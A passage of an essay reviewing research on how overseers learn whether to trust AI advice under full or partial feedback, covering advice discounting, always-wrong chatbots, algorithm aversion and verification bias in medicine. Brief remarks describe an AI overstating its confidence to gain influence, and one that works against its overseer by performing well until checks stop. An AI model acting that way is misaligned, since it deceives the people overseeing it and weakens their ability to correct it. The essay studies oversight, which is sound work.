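Yaniv's students lost little accuracy by discounting advice. The advice cut their average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight they gave it would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6 per cent, a gain small enough to be chance. But they were estimating dates, so they could move part of the way towards the advice. A doctor choosing between two antibiotics has to accept or reject a recommendation, and if she discounts advice, she overrides recommendations that she should have accepted.

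### Why people favour their own opinion

Yaniv's explanation is that the judge knows the reasons for her own opinion but not the adviser's reasons, so her own opinion seems better supported. Consistent with this, the better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons for their opinions, gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33.

Two later findings count against the simplest version of this account, in which people discount advice because they remember their own evidence. If that were right, they should discount advice less when their evidence is out of sight. But according to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Soll and Mannes found that removing the cues behind people's first opinions did not make them more open to advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that people also discount advice in novel situations, where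 neither side has much evidence. Another version of the account fits both findings: once people hold an opinion, they may look for reasons to support it, including reasons that played no part in forming it.

### Reputations

A judge who meets the same adviser repeatedly can learn how good the advice is. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight judges gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Judges distinguished good advisers from poor ones, although they discounted advice from both. They formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, which implies an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

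Uneven revision would make an early failure harder to recover from. The overseer with the Beta(8,2) belief lowered her estimate of a good AI to 72.7 per cent after one failure. If she counted that failure twice, her estimate would fall to 8/12, or 66.7 per cent. With full feedback, she would then need to see four successes in a row, instead of one, before consulting the AI again. With partial feedback, she sees no successes whether she counts the failure once or twice.

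### Agreement in place of feedback

People often have to judge advisers without learning the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that a judge can still learn from how often an adviser agrees with her. On a question with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

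*agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)*

where *a* is the judge's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent accurate adviser in 62 per cent of cases, and with a 60 per cent accurate one in 54 per cent. She can therefore tell which adviser is better without hearing a single correct answer.

She would be wrong to treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy. She would rate the better adviser at 62 per cent, below her own accuracy of 70 per cent, although that adviser is right in 63 per cent of the cases where they disagree. Even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70 per cent of the time.

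A person's own confidence can help her judge an adviser. Suppose she feels sure in half of all cases and is right in 90 per cent of those, and guesses in the other half. When she guesses, every adviser agrees with her half the time, so she learns nothing from agreement. When she is sure, a perfect adviser agrees with her 90 per cent of the time, and an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees 74 per cent of the time. This 16-point gap is twice the gap across all cases. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this, learning more from agreement and disagreement when they feel sure.

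The researchers tested the idea with a task in which two boxes of dots flash on a screen and the judge says which has more. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 46 judges worked with four virtual advisers, and half of the judges heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Judges relied more on the accurate advisers whether or not they heard the tone. Those who didn't hear it also rated the accurate advisers as more trustworthy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

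The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy separately. One adviser was right in 8 of every 10 cases but agreed with the judge in only 6, and another was right in 6 but agreed in 8. Both agreed with her equally often when she was right. When she was wrong, the accurate adviser usually corrected her and the other usually repeated her mistake. Judges without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, and accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far these judges changed their answers, but less than agreement did. With feedback, accuracy influenced trust more than agreement did, but agreement still increased trust.

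Agreement is a useful guide to how far to trust an adviser only if the adviser and the person make different mistakes. If a hospital's AI learned from the past decisions of a doctor's department, it may make the same mistakes she does, and she could come to trust it most in cases where both are unreliable.

### Choosing whom to hear from

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) examined whether people also seek out advisers who agree with them in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. They ran nine experiments and analysed data from 360 participants. In each experiment, participants first worked with two advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each new question. Some participants did the dots task without feedback. Others dated historical events, and some of those participants saw the correct answers while getting to know the advisers. The table shows how often participants chose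 the first adviser in each pair.

| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% (no clear preference) | 67% |
| Agrees more or agrees less | 61% | 63% | 52% (no clear preference) |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% (no clear preference) | 49% (no clear preference) | 83% |

The agreement formula helps explain why participants without feedback could pick out the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. They answered about 71 per cent of the questions correctly on dots and 59 per cent on dates, so agreement revealed less about an adviser's accuracy on dates. They also had 60 questions with each adviser on dots and only 15 on dates. On average, the more accurate adviser agreed with them on about five more questions than the other adviser did in the dots task, but on only about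 half a question more in the dates task, which is too small a difference to notice.

The last row is the most relevant to oversight. Without feedback, participants as a group were evenly split between an adviser whose answers stayed close to the truth and one whose answers stayed close to the participant's own. Some always chose the accurate adviser, and others always chose the agreeing one. In the dates task, the accurate adviser had reduced participants' average error by nearly 10 years and the agreeing one by less than 2. With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser five times out of six.

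The evidence that people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy is mixed. Jaquiery and Yeung expected participants without feedback to prefer the agreeing adviser to the accurate one, but they didn't. Perhaps some participants became suspicious of an adviser who agreed even with their guesses. The results also don't establish that feedback removes the preference for agreement, since the difference between 63 and 52 per cent could be due to chance.

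### Knowing that an adviser is better, and using it

Feedback helps people identify the better adviser, but they may still use the advice poorly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy people lose as a result. Participants watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved in the same direction, and marked that direction on a circle. An answer within 10 degrees of the truth counted as accurate, and a random guess would be accurate 11 per cent of the time. Participants also stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and saw the true direction.

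Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers and knew the advisers were artificial agents. The researchers built each adviser from the participant's record, changing at most one of three traits: accuracy, average confidence, and how closely confidence tracked accuracy from trial to trial.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised accuracy from 42 to 51 per cent. To estimate how much further accuracy could rise, the researchers built a Bayesian model that started with no information about either party's abilities. It learned from the same feedback as the participant and chose the most probable direction, given both answers and both confidence ratings. The second experiment, with 43 people, also disclosed both parties' traits before each block. The table shows how many percentage points participants' final accuracy fell short of the model's.

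| Adviser, compared with the participant | Feedback only | Feedback and disclosed traits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence tracks accuracy closely | 8 | 6 |
| The same on all three traits | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident on average | 4 | No clear gap |
| 20 points more confident on average | 3 (could be chance) | No clear gap |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 (could be chance) | No clear gap |
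| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 | No clear gap |

Participants missed out on the most potential benefit when they had the more accurate advisers. In the first experiment, they gained 16 points with the more accurate adviser but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying every answer. They had noticed the difference, since they rated that adviser about 10 points more accurate than themselves, but on average they moved less than halfway towards the adviser's answers.

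Across all seven advisers, the average weight of advice was 0.36 in the first experiment, when weighting the advice and one's own judgment equally would have been about right. Telling participants the advisers' traits barely changed the average, which was then 0.35. People therefore discount advice even when they see the outcomes and know the adviser's record. Participants also paid too little attention to how sure the adviser was on a given trial, and gave extra weight to advisers who sounded more confident on average but were no more accurate. An agent that overstates its confidence, like the one in the Confidence Game, might therefore gain influence even if its user sees every result.

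People differed widely in how well they used advice. The third of participants whose use of advice came closest to the model's gained 13 points on average. The third furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. Participants who could tell when they were likely to be right generally used advice better.

### When the judge sees only one adviser's result

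When these experiments gave feedback on individual answers, it always revealed the correct answer. In the dots task, a tone was enough to do this because there were only two possible answers. A judge who ignored an adviser still found out whether the adviser had been right, so she kept getting evidence that could correct her distrust. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, participants couldn't choose an adviser until the learning phase was over, so their preferences didn't affect what they learned.

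Suppose instead that the judge must pick one of two advisers for each case, act on the advice and see only how that turns out. One adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. She tries each once and from then on uses whichever has the better record. There is a 12 per cent chance that the better adviser fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. She then never goes back to the better adviser, because its recorded success rate stays at zero and the other's never falls that low. If she saw both advisers' results for 60 cases, the chance that the worse one would have the better record is under 1 per cent.

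Agreement might partly make up for the unseen outcome, provided the person still hears what the other adviser would have recommended, as the doctor choosing between two antibiotics does. But if she judges the AI by how often it agrees with her, every override counts against it, regardless of how well the drug she didn't choose would have worked.

None of these experiments put a judge in that position. The closest test, *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010), is about trusting strangers. Participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the people were, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Participants who learned how every person would have behaved, including those they hadn't trusted, became less cynical than participants who got no feedback or got feedback only on the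 people they trusted. That last group had one-sided feedback, like the BeanFest players who saw results only for the beans they ate.

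## What have experiments with AI advice shown about feedback?

Most experiments with AI advice either show participants the correct answer after each case or show them nothing. When only two answers are possible, showing the correct one is full feedback. A search found no experiment that compares how partial and full feedback affect reliance on AI. In the closest experiment, on delegating mathematics problems, every participant got partial feedback. The other experiments show how much people learn about an AI from seeing the correct answers, and that they learn little without them.

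### A model that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful model always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the model's answer.

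| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view on the fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Correct answer | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | None | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Correct answer | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | None | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Correct answer | Sure, right half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

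The third experiment gives the best evidence about feedback, because the researchers randomly chose who got it. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded people far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded people slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Feedback did not always improve people's decisions. In the third experiment, the model's last answer was always wrong, and participants had been 95 per cent confident, on average, in their own correct answer. Two thirds of those who had seen the helpful model succeed four times gave up their correct answer. Judged by the outcome, they relied on the model too much, but their choice is easier to defend given what they knew, because the model had been right every time until then.

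The 61 per cent in the first experiment is also more reasonable than it looks. The overseer who began with a Beta(8,2) belief would still put an AI's accuracy at 8/14, or 57 per cent, after four failures in a row. If she were only guessing herself, she would expect to do better by following it. Jones and colleagues' participants had good reason to feel unsure, since they got only 49 per cent of the 30 questions right at the start.

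Participants generally began with high trust, and feedback did more to lower it than to raise it. In the first experiment, participants sided with the unhelpful model in 56 per cent of disagreements in the first round and 35 per cent in the fourth. For the helpful model, the share rose from 80 to 95 per cent. An overseer who starts out trusting an AI keeps accepting its recommendations, so she can see its failures and correct her view if someone tells her the outcomes.

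### Noticing an error without blaming the adviser

In the first four conversations of the second experiment, participants without feedback sided with the helpful model in 83 per cent of disagreements and with the unhelpful one in 53 per cent. This gap appeared in the first conversation, before the model had any record, so participants were probably reacting to the arguments themselves. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted both models equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

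The design of Jones and colleagues' experiments also removed a clue that people often use to judge an AI, which is how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021) had studied people who rely on this clue when they get little information about an AI's performance. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, every model, helpful or not, agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations, so anyone judging by agreement would have rated them all the same. In ordinary use, a model that is always wrong would often contradict things a person knows well, so the person might catch it sooner.

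Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received AI recommendations without explicit feedback, and as a group they also didn't change how they used the advice over time. They updated their beliefs too little, and the size of the update depended on their confidence and on whether the AI agreed with them.

People can learn from an AI's track record without having a conversation with it. Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. With feedback, 25 per cent adopted a helpful AI's answer and 6 per cent adopted an unhelpful AI's. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. The messages persuaded fewer people than the conversations did, but people seem to have learned from the AI's record in much the same way.

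The participants had no money at stake and only five short conversations in one sitting. The model had also been instructed to be wrong, which few of them worked out. Those who saw the unhelpful model fail repeatedly were about as likely to attribute the failures to honest error as to deliberate deception. The difference matters to an overseer because an AI that makes honest mistakes may be reliable elsewhere, while one that is working against her may perform well until she stops checking.

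### Do explanations help?

Many developers explain an AI's recommendations, hoping to help people see when to trust them. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations help only if people can also find out whether the AI was right. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

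Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Berger and colleagues cite a separate review of 124 studies that found feedback in only 6.

The table shows their estimates of synergy, the performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

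| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative. In studies that gave both, the estimate was positive, but it rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between studies, which may have differed in other ways. For example, researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues checked for several such differences, and the direction of the results held.

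Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, directly tested the combination of explanations and feedback, and their results don't support that account. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged each couple alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, a chart of what influenced the AI's predictions in general, or one for its prediction about that couple. Half also learned what the couple had decided.

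Feedback increased the weight participants gave the AI's predictions by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller, less certain effect. The AI was more accurate than most participants, so they should have gained from relying on it more, but their accuracy improved much less than their trust did. After seeing the AI's predictions, participants reduced their average error by 15 per cent with neither feedback nor explanations, 19 per cent with feedback alone, 16 to 17 per cent with explanations alone, and 21 to 22 per cent with both. The gain in accuracy from feedback was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments.

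Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. For speed dating at least, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between studies. In that setting, a person can learn very little from ten couples about which explanations to believe. A single date is also a poor test of a forecast, because a forecast of 70 per cent may have been good even if the couple never meet again.

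### Algorithm aversion

In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, feedback raised reliance on the AI overall, but lowered it on the next case when the AI's advice had just made a participant's prediction worse. Many people expect the drop in reliance to dominate, largely because of a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) that popularized the term "algorithm aversion". In their five experiments, people saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, and then chose whose forecasts to use. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were more reluctant to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

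These experiments came close to comparing partial with full feedback, because some people saw one forecaster's results and others saw both. But the researchers decided what each person saw, so it didn't depend on that person's choices. Aversion to an algorithm would do more lasting harm under partial feedback, because an overseer who stops using the algorithm also stops seeing its results.

Later evidence is divided. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, list two experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm faster than from a human adviser after bad advice, and six in which people relied on an algorithm more after seeing it do well. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, set out to explain why people avoid AI in some settings and prefer it to human experts in others,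 such as forecasting share prices.

The largest body of contrary evidence is in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, where Lin examined 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by people with diabetes. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the rise in use after their own mistakes. Lin then ran a laboratory experiment in which people judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than their own when they made a single decision, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but judged their own more harshly when they decided repeatedly.

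Insulin dosing may suit this kind of learning unusually well. A patient sees only the blood sugar that follows the dose she took, but she can also learn something from it about the other dose. If she takes less than the algorithm advised and her blood sugar stays high, the larger dose would probably have been better. The doctor choosing between two antibiotics can't make this kind of inference, so the 221,000 decisions are weaker evidence about her case than one might expect from their number.

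Nor does persistent overriding always come from aversion, as de Véricourt and Gurkan's model showed.

### When people can see what they gave up

Gill and colleagues studied what people do after overriding an algorithm when they can see how its advice would have turned out. They had 88 people each play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a human opponent. In each round, the player made a first choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation and either switched or stayed. The player then saw the opponent's move and could tell what result each option would have brought, so feedback was full.

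Players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. The table shows how often they rejected advice, depending on what happened in the previous round. The last column excludes cases where the algorithm agreed with the player.

| Previous round | Rejected the next advice | Only when the algorithm disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice and won | 21% | 16% |
| Accepted advice and drew | 28% | 28% |
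| Accepted advice and lost | 33% | 37% |
| Rejected advice and won | 55% | 79% |
| Rejected advice and drew | 56% | 79% |
| Rejected advice and lost | 39% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, rejecting advice "consistently reinforces rejecting advice again". The figures show a less consistent pattern, since losing after rejecting advice made players more willing to accept it. Players treated a draw as favourably as a win when they had rejected the algorithm's advice, but not when they had followed it.

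Some of the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table arises because most cases in the bottom half come from players who often reject advice. When Gill and colleagues compared each player's choices only with that player's other choices, and counted all advice, players were no more likely to reject advice after rejecting it and losing than after accepting it and drawing.

The forgone outcome affected players only after a loss. If a player lost after rejecting advice that would have won, she became more willing to accept the next recommendation. If she won, whether the algorithm's choice would have lost made no detectable difference. This is a milder form of the confirmation bias that Palminteri and colleagues found. Showing an overseer the forgone outcome may therefore help mainly when her own choice has gone badly.

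The players' slow learning is partly understandable. Always following the algorithm would have raised the chance of winning a round from 31 to 35 per cent and cut the chance of losing from 35 to 31 per cent. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this would add about 5 points over 50 rounds, but luck alone typically changes the total by about 6. Players also gave considerable weight to early luck. The more often the algorithm's advice would have lost in the first 20 rounds, the more they rejected it later, and early successes had the opposite effect. The results of their own first choices in those rounds did not clearly influence this.

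### Sixty delegations with partial feedback

One of these experiments put participants in the overseer's position, where their choice determined which result they saw. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people to delegate 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a randomly chosen person or an AI. After each choice, participants learned only whether their pick had solved the problem. The table lists this experiment with the others.

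| Study | What participants saw | Did the researchers vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning from an Unknown DGP* | Nothing | No |
| Jones and colleagues | The correct answer or nothing | Yes |
| Ahn and colleagues | The actual outcome or nothing | Yes |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | The algorithm's results, a human's, both or neither | Yes, whatever participants chose |
| Gill and colleagues | The outcomes of both options | No |
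| Lin, insulin records | Presumably blood sugar after the dose taken | No |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | The result of the chosen option | No |

Half of the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each kind. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After the 60 trials, participants made a final decision about who should solve ten problems of each kind.

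The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. Some participants saw an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to humans. Among 117 participants, 34 per cent of the Morgan group gave the AI every problem, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

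An earlier, larger sample of 309 people showed the first effect but not the second. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these people misjudged which problems were hard for humans. For the later sample, they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

No group saw both results, so nobody can tell how many of these errors came from missing outcomes, but a rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose a participant gives 15 of the easy problems to people and 15 to the AI. People are better on these problems by 12 percentage points, yet there is about a 30 per cent chance that the AI does at least as well in her sample. If she saw both results on all 30 problems, that chance would be about 18 per cent. Full feedback would help, but 30 problems are too few to show people's advantage reliably.

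Giving every problem to the AI was also a small mistake. It would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. An overseer who never trusts the AI would give every problem to people, and only 10.1 would be solved.

The way the AI was presented may have affected how much evidence participants saw, as well as how they interpreted it. Participants expected less of the black box and gave it fewer problems during the trials, so they saw fewer of its results. With full feedback, both groups would have seen the same amount of evidence about the AI, and any remaining difference would have come from how they interpreted it.

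*Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes an experiment that would come closer to making the missing comparison. Some participants would get feedback only on the AI's accuracy, and others on both the AI's recommendation and their own first judgement. To match the overseer's position fully, a third group would see only the result of whichever of the two they had followed.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

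Dreyfuss and Raux designed the delegation experiment to test a theory about why people misread an AI's results. In this theory, which they call human projection, people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. People wouldn't expect a child who can't add two small numbers to do algebra, but an AI that fails the sum may still solve the algebra.

The first test of the assumption used 414 problems from a school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, solved 82 per cent of them and people solved 67 per cent. A problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Yet 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, these participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by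 about 3 points. Another 222 participants, who predicted other people's answers, lowered their estimates by about 6.5 points.

Participants also learned more from results that would be surprising in a human. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it more than a success on an easy one. Later AI systems may have different strengths, but generalising this way could still mislead people wherever the problems that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for humans.

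With partial feedback, this habit can keep a person's mistake alive. Dreyfuss and Raux analyse the problem with a concept called Berk–Nash equilibrium. A person is in such an equilibrium if her choice is the best one given her belief, and her belief fits the results of that choice as well as any belief her view of the world allows. Nothing she sees then gives her a reason to change. Suppose she knows how able people are and thinks of an AI's ability as a single number, so that an AI which beats people at one kind of problem must beat them at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove three results about her:

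1. Never using the AI is always an equilibrium. She sees none of its results, so a low opinion of it can last indefinitely.
2. Using it for only one kind of problem is never an equilibrium, even if that is the best plan. When she sees the AI beat people at hard problems, she concludes that it must beat them at easy ones too.
3. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if the AI does well enough over both kinds of problem combined.

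The first result resembles the problem of the overseer who dropped a good AI after one failure, except that here even an unlimited amount of the evidence she gets won't help. In the second, a person has plenty of results but interprets them using the wrong theory. But more than half of participants in the experiment chose the supposedly unstable plan, so full projection describes at most a minority of them. A doctor who already thinks of an AI as good with children and poor with kidney disease would avoid the second problem too.

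A field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey suggests how much an odd mistake can damage trust in an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had answered the wrong question. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable error, and advice on brands of baby food would be an unreasonable one.

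Trust fell 75 per cent further in the group that saw the strange errors. When participants were offered a link to either the chatbot, Dewey, or parenting articles, 39 per cent of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Only 1.3 and 3.3 per cent, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, but someone put off by one absurd reply would never have learned that.

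### Required use as a source of evidence

An organisation can make an overseer less likely to drop a good AI by requiring her to use it for a while. The overseer with the Beta(8,2) belief had a 35 per cent chance of eventually dropping an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. If her hospital requires her to hand over her first 50 cases before she goes back to her own rule, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, because the AI's record will usually have recovered from an unlucky start by then. If the AI is right only 65 per cent of the time, she gets about five fewer right answers in those 50 cases than she would alone. Without the requirement, she would get about one fewer before dropping it.

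The calculation assumes that she learns every outcome and reads it correctly, but the experiments give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Jones and colleagues' participants had to hear the model's advice in all five conversations, yet those without feedback ended up trusting a model that was always wrong as much as one that was always right. Requiring people to use a model therefore gives them evidence about it only if someone also tells them the results.

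People may keep their first opinion of an algorithm even after seeing its results. Gill and colleagues' players had to look at the algorithm's advice in every round and could see how it would have done. The half who rejected the advice most often did worse than their opponents, the other half did better, and the gap between the two groups grew as the game went on. Gill and colleagues also cite a field study by Liu and colleagues (2022), in which store managers kept their initial attitudes towards an algorithm even after it had brought good results.

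None of these studies compared people who had to follow an AI with people who were free to ignore it, so they can't show whether requiring people to follow it corrects wrong beliefs. They do suggest that a requirement should cover both easy and hard cases, and that overseers should see the results for each separately. An overseer who assumes the AI finds the same cases hard that people do would otherwise see it succeed on hard cases and wrongly conclude that she can trust it on easy ones too.

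## How do clinical services check the option they did not take?

Doctors faced unseen outcomes long before they had AI to advise them. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that the patient was ill. Health services recover part of the missing evidence, mostly by checking some patients whom doctors would normally leave alone, or by tracing those who fall ill later.

### The audit cycle

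The most common method is clinical audit, which runs in a cycle:

1. Set a standard, for example that every patient with a certain kind of head injury should have a scan within an hour.
2. Measure how often staff meet it.
3. Compare the result with the standard.
4. Change something, such as the staffing or the form that doctors fill in.
5. Measure again.

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs national audits of this kind for conditions such as stroke, cancer and diabetes (*Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*).

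Ordinary follow-up begins with something a doctor did, so it tends to miss errors of omission. Suppose 100 patients with head injuries needed a scan and 70 had one. The radiology department can look up how those 70 fared, but it has no record of the other 30, some of whom may have gone to a different hospital when they got worse. Auditors will find those 30 only if they start from a list of everyone who arrived with a head injury.

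Even a thorough audit of this kind measures only whether doctors followed the standard, not how patients would have done under the other option. If the standard is bad, a hospital can meet it every time and still harm patients.

### Verification bias

Doctors learn how often a test is wrong by comparing its results with those of a more definitive test, such as a biopsy. They usually do this only after a positive result, because few people would agree to a biopsy after a negative one. This selective checking biases the test's measured accuracy, a problem called verification bias.

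Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them are ill. Of the ill patients, 80 test positive (a sensitivity of 80 per cent), and of the 900 healthy patients, 810 test negative (a specificity of 90 per cent). Doctors check all the positives but only one in ten of the negatives.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, all checked | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
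| Negative and checked | 2 | 81 | 83 |

Of the patients the doctors checked, 82 were ill and 171 were healthy. The test found 80 of the ill patients and cleared 81 of the healthy ones, so its sensitivity seems to be 98 per cent and its specificity 47 per cent. In fact, it misses a fifth of all ill patients and raises a false alarm for a tenth of all healthy ones. If the test were an AI, its overseers would wrongly think that it almost never missed the disease and raised a false alarm for about half of the healthy patients.

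Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked negatives contain the same share of ill patients as the checked ones:

*estimated ill patients among the negatives = ill patients found × all negatives ÷ negatives checked*

In this example, the correction gives 2 × 830 ÷ 83, or 20, patients with the disease. The same calculation gives 810 healthy patients, so the corrected sensitivity and specificity match the true values of 80 and 90 per cent. Multiplying by 830 ÷ 83, or ten, is the same as dividing by the one-in-ten chance of a check. EXP3 adjusts its losses in the same way, and analysts use the same method to reweight decision logs.

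The correction works only if the chance of a check depends on the test result and other recorded facts, and not on the disease itself. Suppose the doctors had instead picked the 83 patients who looked unwell, and 8 of them were ill. The formula would then estimate 80 missed cases instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 50 per cent. An analyst could correct for each group separately, but only if the doctors had recorded who looked unwell.

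In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) repeat the usual advice to check a random share of the negatives. Their data show how hard this can be. In a study of prostate cancer screening, 221 men had negative results on all three tests, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted something on his scan. The standard correction uses his result to represent the other 220 men, even though he was given the biopsy because he differed from them.

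A second problem with random checks is that they find very few missed cases. If the 83 patients had included one ill patient instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 89 per cent, and with three it would be 73 per cent. In about 12 per cent of such samples, the doctors would find no missed cases and put the test's sensitivity at 100 per cent. In another 13 per cent, they would find four or more and put it at 67 per cent or less.

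Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that corrected estimates in published studies can depend heavily on a few missed cases. A study of a cervical cancer test in 435 participants reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, which a single missed case would have cut to 70 per cent. A study of a heart scan in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases, and seven fewer or eight more would have changed its estimate of 65 per cent by only about 3 points. In a simulated screening study of 5,000 patients, where a tenth were checked and the lowest scorers were checked least, the corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from 100 fully checked patients. An organisation that spot-checks the cases its AI cleared should therefore plan its checks around the number of errors it expects to find, which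 may be tiny even if it makes many checks.

Doctors can also wait and see who falls ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Waiting is cheaper and safer than testing everyone, but a small clot may dissolve unnoticed, and the study would then count a wrong scan result as correct.

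### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Breast screening has a national system for checking the option not taken. In England, women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. If the people who read it see nothing suspicious, the screening service has no reason to contact the woman until the next round. A cancer diagnosed before then is called an interval cancer.

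According to *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, the service finds these cancers with a computer system that combines the screening records with the national cancer registry. The system gives every eligible woman with breast cancer a screening history, whichever hospital diagnosed her. The equivalent for an overseer would be a register of what happened to the people whose cases she closed.

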